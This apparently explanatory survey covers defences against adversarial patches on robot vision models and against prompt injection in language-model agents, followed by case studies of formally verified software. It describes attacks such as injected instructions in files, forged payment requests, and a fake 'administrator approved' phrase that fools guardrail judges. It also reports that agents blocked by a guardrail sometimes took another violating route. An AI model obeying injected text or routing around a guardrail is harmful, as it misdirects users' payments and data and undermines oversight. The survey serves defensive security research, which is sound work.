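### A certificate for robots that see a printed patch

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. An attacker can disrupt them by placing a printed pattern, or patch, where the camera will see it. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers an attacker who must design the patch using only the beginning of the robot's run.

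*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a certificate against such patches. The defence uses a fixed set of masks, each blanking out one square of the image, spaced so that wherever a patch up to a given size appears, at least one mask covers it completely. For example, masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 pixels are enough for any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

For each decision, the program applies one mask to the image and runs the model on the masked image to get an action. It then adds each possible second mask in turn and checks how much the action changes. If no second mask changes it by more than a set tolerance, the robot carries out the action from the single-mask image. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so this action is close to what the model would have chosen without seeing the patch. This holds for any pattern the attacker prints, even if the attacker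 knows the defence and moves the patch between decisions. A run gets a certificate only if every decision in it passes.

Lu and colleagues set the tolerance using conformal prediction on attack-free runs. They permit a miss rate of 50%, so up to half of attack-free runs may fail to get a certificate. A lower miss rate would certify more runs but allow larger differences between actions.

The table shows average results in simulation, where the attacks were flat patches or altered textures on objects. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and every decision passed the check.

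| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The certified rates apply only to these attacks, and a different patch could make more decisions fail the check. When a decision fails the check, the program still carries out its best available action and marks the run as uncertified, so an operator who relies on the certificate would need to make the robot stop instead.

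Lu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that picked up and placed objects, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in nine trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defence. Only three of those six runs were certified. The improvement from four to six is weak evidence that the defence helps, because a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time if the defence had no effect.

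A certified run can still fail, because the guarantee covers whether the actions are consistent, not whether the task succeeds. For example, if a mask hides the cup as well as the patch, the model may consistently reach for the wrong place. Lu and colleagues prove that the task will succeed only by also assuming that every run whose actions are consistent in this way completes the task, which is most of what an operator would want to know.

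The defence also requires a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, certifying a single action takes at least 65 runs of the model. The size limit applies to how large the patch appears in the image, so a patch that is small enough when the arm starts to move may exceed the limit as the camera on the arm's wrist gets closer.

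## Experiments with language-model agents that read hostile content

A software agent that pays bills or books travel has to read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into this content, for example in a hotel review, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Like the attacker who put a printed patch in front of a robot's camera, this attacker only has to change a small part of the environment, and needs no access to the model.

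### Resisting the attack or restricting the agent

Databases used to have a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, engineers solved this by setting the structure of each query before inserting the user's input, so the input could no longer act as a command. This solution does not work inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data.

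Many defences therefore try to make the model resist hostile content through training, reminders or filters. None of these methods comes with a guarantee, and adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested.

An enforcement layer restricts the agent's actions instead. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, describe an agent that looks for security flaws in a client's websites. Its operator permits up to 10,000 web requests, of two kinds, and only to the client's own addresses. If the agent follows an instruction on one of those sites to send its findings elsewhere, the layer blocks the request because the address is not the client's, without having to recognise the page as hostile. David and colleagues prove that the agent cannot exceed such limits, whatever the model does, provided that every action passes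 through the layer before it takes effect. They checked the core of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

A fixed list of addresses would not suit an agent that pays bills, since some bills come from new suppliers. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from.

### One payment request

Suppose a user writes, "Please pay the bill in this file." According to the description in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL processes this request in four steps.

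1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the file. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts an account number and an amount, and calls the payment tool with those two values.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It reads the file and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. A second model, which cannot call any tools, reads the file and returns the account number and the amount. The interpreter labels both as untrusted because they came from the file.
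4. Before the payment goes out, a policy function looks at the tool, the two values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If an attacker has added a line to the file telling the agent to change the user's password, the line has no effect, because the program contains no call that changes passwords and the planning model never receives the line.

If the attacker has instead replaced the account number, the program stays the same but the money would go to the wrong person. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This rule would stop the transfer, but it would also stop payment of a genuine bill, because the account number on that bill is labeled untrusted too. One solution is to ask the user to confirm the payment. If the user had typed the account number and the amount in the request, both would count as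 trusted and the payment would go through.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes email and banking, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections succeeded within their threat model. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent.

The phrase "within their threat model" excludes two attacks that succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document described, and CaMeL's stated guarantees do not cover that. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack because it contained the text the benchmark searches for.

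### Flows that the tracking misses

CaMeL's protection depends on labels following the data everywhere. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found places where the labels don't follow the data.

One gap in CaMeL is that conditions can leak secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only if some fact about a secret is true. The variable's final value reveals that fact whether or not the change happens. But CaMeL raises the variable's label only on the branch that runs, so if the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label.

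Another gap is in the retry loop, which is ordinary Python code outside the tracked interpreter. When a program fails, the loop requests a new one from the planning model. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on secret data, but the next attempt starts without a label recording this. Most tracking systems allow a leak of one yes-or-no fact per run, but CaMeL's loop can leak one on each retry, and the tracking does not cover the total. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which reduces the leak but provides no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted.

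These are failures of implementation, although CaMeL never had a proof that its tracking was complete. Its designers named formalisation as important future work.

FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, has a theorem, but only for one fixed way of running an agent. It deliberately does not track secrets through a program's decisions. It can also let values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, pass a check on the grounds that they carry little information. Its designers left this option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues accept that each choice is defensible, but object that an auditor looking at a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak.

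### A machine-checked alternative

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different untrusted ones, any result labelled as trusted has the same probability distribution in both, although the untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is working. The Lean proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agent, but not the network request that fetches the model's answers.

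An agent under such strict tracking could do very little, because reading one web page would taint everything after it. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, handles this in two ways. It tests its program on simulated accounts until the program works, so the retries never involve real data. The program may also "endorse" a particular piece of outside data, declaring it trustworthy. The model decides what to endorse before the agent reads anything from outside.

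The researchers tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. They also ran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. For CaMeL, the table includes only the runs that finished.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
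| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 63% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |

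Both successful attacks on Randori targeted the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent's program had endorsed the file in advance. Without the endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also cannot complete the task when the file is genuine. The theorem held in both runs. It guarantees that untrusted data affects a payment only through a declared endorsement, so it does not prevent attacks that use a forged file the program has endorsed.

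The figure of two in 1,296 runs overstates how thoroughly the enforcement was tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary. Planning before reading is enough to stop these attacks, so the labels matter only in the other 47 combinations (423 runs). Even if every attack in those 47 combinations had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.6%. The attacks also came with the benchmark, so they were not tailored to Randori.

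Policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. With only 16 tasks, the 95% interval around 38% runs from about 11% to 64%. But TypeGuard, which has similar policies, also dropped from 15 to 8 completed tasks out of 21 on AgentDojo's Slack messaging suite, where CaMeL completed 7. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, which a strict policy has to forbid.

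*APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps the agent find another route after a refusal. In the paper's harsher test condition, agents using the system completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack. Agents using a FIDES-style configuration, which tracked labels and checked them at sensitive actions, completed 36% to 45%. APPA's developers built that configuration, so Microsoft's own version might do better.

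### Agents that instruct other agents

In larger systems, one agent often delegates work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that such a system is not secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent gets a summary of job applicants from a database agent and asks a messaging agent to send it to a colleague. The summary contains an injected instruction. Each agent treats the results of its own tools as untrusted, but the messaging agent receives the summary as part of its instructions, which it trusts, so it also sends the applicants' data to the attacker.

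Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for trusted instructions and for data. The planning model never sees the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

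On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models, with 949 attacked cases each. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so these attacks cannot show whether enforcement helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work.

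In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point.

### Progent and adaptive attackers

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, but does not track where data came from. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as the task proceeds. The check is ordinary code, but an attacker may be able to influence the model that writes the rules. The Progent paper reports that the system reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

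In the 2026 test mentioned earlier, Narisetty and colleagues at the security startup LaunchSafe attacked the enforcement layer Progent. Their adaptive text presented the malicious action as routine and already approved, to persuade the rule-writing model to permit it. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent.

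This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers. The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one hand-written template, and its mild wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. One of the three groups of tasks had no successful attacks even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. Without that group, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

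In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of ten defences on five models. For each target, a language model rewrote the injected text six times, seeing only how often each version had worked. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
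| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Tracks the origin of sensitive values | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Separate planning and tracked data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack got past PIGuard, a filter that looks for instructions, by not including any. In one case, it added to a bill an ordinary-looking notice that the payee's account had changed, and the agent paid the attacker.

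The adaptive attack succeeded much less often against the enforcement layers. Across the five models, it succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of cases against Progent and in at most 1.8% against CaMeL. All the successes against CaMeL were in travel tasks, so some may again be quoted hotel reviews.

A determined attacker could probably succeed more often than the simulated one, which did not know which defence it faced. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test, so they describe the measured rates as lower bounds.

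The filters did worst when users left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 54% of such cases, compared with 17% when the user's request specified everything. Progent showed this pattern only with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where 5 of 24 such attacks succeeded, compared with less than 4% of other attacks.

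Low attack rates can also mean that an agent does very little. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 47% to 7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 37% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How well these defenses work also depends on the setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success, though this result may not apply to other versions of the two systems. This may be because a shell can do almost anything, so a rule that lets an agent use it prevents little.

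### Guardrails that rely on a fallible judge

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that code can easily enforce some rules, such as a daily cap on the total sent to each recipient, which would stop a thousand individually permitted transfers of £100. But code cannot reliably check whether an email contains personal information. A guardrail that checks for this needs a judge, usually another language model, and the judge will make mistakes.

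Conformal prediction can limit those mistakes under ordinary conditions. The judge gives each proposed action a score, and the guardrail blocks actions whose score reaches a threshold. The engineer sets the threshold using actions that people have labelled as violations. If future violations are exchangeable with these, the chance of missing one stays below a chosen target. For a task with H steps and a total tolerated risk of δ, a target of δ/H per step is enough, because the risks across the steps add up to at most δ.

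An attacker breaks the exchangeability by changing what the judge reads, for instance by adding a few words to a web page, while the harmful action stays the same. Suppose the attacker can add only a limited number of words, and let η be the most that these words can increase the chance of a missed violation at any threshold. Ray proves that

probability of an unsafe run ≤ δ + Hη.

Calibration on benign data therefore does not protect against an attacker. To restore the original bound, the engineer has to verify an upper limit on η and subtract it, which gives a per-step target of δ/H − η.

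For ten steps and an allowed total risk of 5%, the ordinary target is 0.5% per step. If η is 0.3%, an attacker can raise the bound on total risk from 5% to 8%. Subtracting η from the target lowers it to 0.2% per step.

That target requires a lot of data. The most cautious threshold the engineer can take from n labelled violations is the lowest score among them, which would have blocked them all. A new violation scores below it with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2% or less only if n is at least 499. With fewer labelled violations, the guardrail can meet the target only by blocking every action, so the guarantee is vacuous. Without an attacker, 199 labelled violations would be enough. If η is 0.5% or more, no amount of data is enough.

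Ray's experiments show how demanding safety guarantees are. In one, 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, including 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. With a 5% target for missed violations, every judge had to block everything, because that target needs at least 19 violations for calibration and only half of the 35 were used for it. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

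Ray then added a fixed 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For the other three, the change could have been due to chance. A margin that covers every threshold would have to be at least as large as these increases, far above the 0.5% per step that the ten-step task allows. Ray did not measure the effect at the stricter threshold that calibration would choose, where it might be smaller. Searching for more attack phrases cannot prove that a margin is large enough.

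Another experiment ran guardrails inside a working agent, with 949 attacked runs in each condition. A guardrail with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A guardrail with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of actions, but attacks still succeeded in 30 runs.

Blocking an action also changed what the agent did next. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The larger judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. An agent that meets a refusal may try something else that is also a violation. Ray proves that data from runs without a guardrail cannot in general show how an agent will respond to one. An engineer who calibrates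 on such data may therefore be using the wrong distribution even if nobody is attacking.

### Harm that passes every check

An enforcement layer can work as designed and still permit harm, partly because somebody has to decide which data to trust. Most systems trust whatever the user types, but a user may paste in text from a hostile website. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed version of FIDES trusts data with a missing label, so one forgotten label can expose the system to attack.

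Another reason is that the harmful action may be one the policy permits. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested several layers of control on simulated requests. The controls blocked all 151 attempts to gain extra privileges, but 96 of 206 prompt injections got through. Every attack that got through used a permitted tool on data of a permitted sensitivity, so it broke no rule. These figures depend on how the researchers built the requests and do not estimate how often real attacks succeed.

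David and colleagues' theorem has similar limits. It does not cover mistakes in the operator's policy, the meaning of the text inside a permitted message, or information that an agent leaks through the timing of its actions. The layer must also have access to enough of each action to check it against the policy. For example, a monitor in the operating system can read the destination address of an encrypted web request but not the kind of request, so it could not enforce the rule that permits only two kinds.

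Finally, these systems control an agent's actions, but an attacker may only need to mislead a reader. A poisoned document can lead an agent to write a false summary without making any forbidden call, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this. False reports also weaken the confirmation step in the payment example, because the user decides whether to approve the payment partly from the agent's report, and the attacker may have written part of that report.

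## Field evidence from systems that carried proofs

Few AI systems in use have carried a formal guarantee, so there is little record of how such guarantees fare against real attackers. Ordinary software has a longer record, because engineers have run operating-system kernels, compilers and network protocols with proofs for more than a decade. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) surveyed a wide range of deployed verified systems. These systems usually have exact specifications, which most learned systems lack, but their proofs also rest on assumptions that an adversary can attack.

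### A helicopter with a compromised camera

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2013 its red team of professional penetration testers attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by researchers on the project, the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

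The project then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, on a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. The developers of seL4 proved that its 10,000 lines of C code behave as specified. They also proved integrity, which means no program can change data unless the access policy permits it. Like a £100 limit in an enforcement layer, this guarantee holds whatever the program does.

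Boeing's engineers expected the camera software to have security flaws, so they confined it to its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running an ordinary copy of Linux. The camera software could send messages to the program that manages the mission, but could not write to that program's memory or contact the flight computer directly. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed the tools on a small quadcopter before engineers with access to the helicopter applied them there.

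In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. The team had all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full control of the camera's virtual machine. One attack used malicious camera software, and another used a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that this helicopter stores flight data through a USB port. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

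This is strong evidence that the isolation worked, because the attackers knew the design and started with one component already under their control. It is weaker evidence of how much the proofs contributed. DARPA (2025) describes the final trial as a repeat of the first, but between the two trials engineers had also split the software into isolated parts and rewritten some of it in a safer programming language. A trial of the same design on an unverified kernel would have shown how much the proofs added.

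The project's proofs also did not cover some attacks. The camera can guide the helicopter, for example by calculating the coordinates of a point on the ground for it to circle. A compromised camera could send false coordinates without violating integrity, because it is allowed to send messages. The mission software checks the camera's data, but the kernel's proofs do not show that this check catches all data that is plausible but false.

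### Bugs outside the proved code

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine code, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

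Over three years, researchers using Csmith reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including earlier versions of CompCert, where the wrong code came from parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version, even after about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The researchers found errors in the middle end, the stage that optimises the program, in every compiler except CompCert.

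Unlike the helicopter trial, this test had a control group, since the same programs exposed errors in every unverified compiler tested. But Csmith generates programs at random and does not adapt them to CompCert, so an attacker who studied CompCert's unproved parts might have found more errors.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that let a group of computers act as one service. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong results.

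Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the study's finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of looking.

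A faulty specification can permit harm even if the proof is correct. MIT's lecture notes give the example of a specification that doesn't require the system to carry out each request at most once. A bank's server could satisfy such a specification and still add £100 to an account twice because the network delivered the request twice.

### A secret key used twice

A repeated message also defeated WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it and the access point agree on a new encryption key through a four-message handshake. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade.

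The encryption combines each packet P with a keystream K, a string of bits computed from the key and a packet number. The encrypted packet is C = P ⊕ K, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If two packets use the same keystream, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

XORing two packets encrypted with the same keystream cancels the keystream, so anyone who knows one packet can read the other. For example, the keystream 0110 encrypts the packet 1010 as 1100 and the packet 0011 as 0101. An attacker who knows the first packet computes 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110 to get the keystream, then 0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011 to get the second packet. The system is therefore secure only if packet numbers never repeat under the same key.

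A device installs the key after receiving the third message of the handshake. If the access point gets no reply, it resends the message. Vulnerable devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the packet number. An attacker within radio range could trigger this by blocking the reply. Vanhoef named the attack KRACK. The white paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that an attacker could replay, decrypt or forge packets, depending on the encryption in use, and could insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages.

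Both theorems were still true. The attacker never learned the key, and the proof for the encryption protocol assumed that packet numbers would not repeat. But the model behind the handshake proof did not specify when a device installs the key, so nobody had proved that the handshake would keep packet numbers from repeating, and the attack made them repeat. Vendors fixed the problem by stopping devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

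### What seL4's proofs assume about the processor

The seL4 proofs cover confidentiality as well as integrity. In a suitably configured system, a program cannot learn about another program's data without permission. But the confidentiality proof covers only the ways of passing information included in its model of the computer, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* puts timing channels outside the proof's scope.

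A timing channel can arise when two programs share a cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. Suppose reading a value takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache and 80 from main memory. A spying program fills the cache with its own data, then lets another program run. Suppose that program uses a particular part of the cache only when a secret bit is 1, which pushes out the spying program's data there. When the spying program reads its data back, a slow read shows that the bit was 1. Repeating this for other bits could reveal a whole encryption key.

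Meltdown and Spectre, two processor attacks disclosed in January 2018, use cache timing to reveal memory that the processor is supposed to protect. A proof that assumes the processor keeps memory private can't rule them out. *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) notes that the proofs of the seL4 kernel model caches only abstractly and do not exclude timing channels. The proofs also did not yet cover the code that starts the kernel. Rounding in neural networks creates a similar gap when a verifier assumes exact arithmetic.

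The seL4 white paper describes a proved limit on how long each kernel operation can take, provided the kernel is configured appropriately. The limit helps a helicopter respond in time, but it does not stop leaks through timing channels, because an attacker can still measure timing differences below the limit. Preventing such leaks was still a research problem in 2019, when the kernel's developers published *Can we prove time protection?*, listed in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

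Such a leak matters even if the operator cares only about control of the aircraft. The flight computer accepts commands with the right cryptographic authentication. If the camera software could steal the key through the cache, an attacker could send valid commands from outside without any write to memory violating the access policy.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work has historically taken years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

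The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run parts of a program on many automatically generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude turned each test into a claim about every input under 64 MB and wrote a proof, which a program called Rocq checked. A reader therefore has to trust Rocq, the model of the computer and the wording of the claim, but not Claude's reasoning.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, says that the proofs led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 for each machine instruction.

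The stated limits show where an attacker could look next.

| Condition of the proof | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 chosen entry points | Other ways an application can call the library |
| Input under 64 MB | A larger file |
| A single thread | Errors that need two threads running at once |
| A static binary | Code that the program loads from separate files as it runs |
| A modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system with fixed memory | Other processors, and faults in real hardware |
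| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | A wrong answer from a program that exits normally |

The choice of processor seriously limits the proof's use in practice. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that RISC-V is easier to model than x86, but x86 is much more widely used. Fixes to a library's source code also help people who run it on x86, but the RISC-V proof does not carry over, because a compiler could introduce an error into one version and not the other. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Zellic and V12 published a proof covering the whole behaviour of one x86 program running on Linux, which they believe is the first of its kind.

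In another part of its project, Anthropic had Claude write an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter matched the standard one, CPython, on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The other 0.05%, about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The proof depends on the description being correct, and the comparison with CPython tests this.

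### Audits of agents and of proofs

Engineers have begun to use the same methods on the software around AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This work led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

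An error of this kind could be serious in an enforcement layer. Suppose the layer checks a payment's recipient, and another operation changes the recipient before the payment goes out. The check would have worked as designed, but the money would go to an unapproved address. Cherny's exercise was a search for bugs by the developer, and it does not show whether an attacker could have exploited any of them. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, reasonably warn that finding bugs this way does not prove the remaining code correct.

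Someone auditing an agent's guarantee also has to compare the advertised claim with the proof. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. It reviewed the code and listed what the developers had proved and what they had assumed. The developers had disclosed unusual assumptions, including that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are correct. An attacker who could make one of those assumptions false would not need to find a mistake in the proof.

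For an agent that makes payments, a similar audit would check that no tool can send money without passing through the enforcement layer, and that the installed policy is the one in the proof. Laboratory tests of such layers used benchmark tasks, so they could not find a forgotten connection in a particular company's system. After these checks, the auditors could give attackers the documentation and full control of the model's output, as in the helicopter trial.

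### Why field cases do not give a failure rate

These cases show which assumptions opponents and testers have broken, but not how often proofs fail. Most attacks never become public, and those that do are not a random sample. Researchers gain more from publishing a successful attack on a famous protocol than from publishing a failed one, while criminals and intelligence agencies may keep working attacks secret.

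Let p be the share of attacks that succeed, a the share of successes that become public, and b the share of failures that become public. Among the public cases, the success rate is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 1% of attacks on one system succeed, and the public hears about half of the successes but only 1% of the failures. The success rate among public cases would be 34%. Now suppose 10% of attacks on a second system succeed, but attackers keep 99% of their successes secret and developers announce 10% of the failures. The public rate would be 1.1%. The second system is ten times easier to attack but looks about thirty times safer. Collecting more public cases would not correct this unless someone could also estimate what share of successes and what share of failures become public.

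Announcements by developers need particular care. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference had failed to break into the HACMS quadcopter. He did not say how many people tried, for how long or with what access, so his report is much weaker evidence than the helicopter trial, which was itself a single exercise.

A long period without known attacks is also weak evidence. WPA2 went more than ten years without one before KRACK, and its weakness was there the whole time. Broad claims that a system is "formally verified" are hard to judge because people use the phrase to mean many different things, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, despite being optimistic about the technique. Counting failures among "verified" systems would therefore mix proofs of very different strength.

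### From exact specifications to learned systems

Testers of ordinary software often have an independent way to check its output. Yang and colleagues compared CompCert with other compilers, and Anthropic compared its interpreter with CPython, so both could run huge numbers of tests without asking a person for the right answer. Testers of a road-sign classifier have no comparable reference program. Comparing several classifiers helps less, because they may all make the same mistake on an altered sign.

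KRACK was also easier to repair than a classifier fooled by a sticker. Once vendors understood the attack, they could add one rule that removed the problem for every key and every packet. Retraining a classifier on one misleading sticker may leave it vulnerable to another, and the engineer has to check again that its performance on other inputs has not changed.

The helicopter's design applies better to language models. Its engineers assumed that an attacker might control the camera software and limited what the software could do, rather than trying to prove it free of flaws. An enforcement layer treats a language model in the same way.

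This approach protects only properties that the system's structure can enforce. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that the approach's benefits shrink when safety depends on large components that must be trusted to work correctly. A learned vision system in a car is often such a component. Isolation can stop a hacked music player from reaching the brakes, but it cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the vision system has missed if nothing else in the car detects pedestrians.
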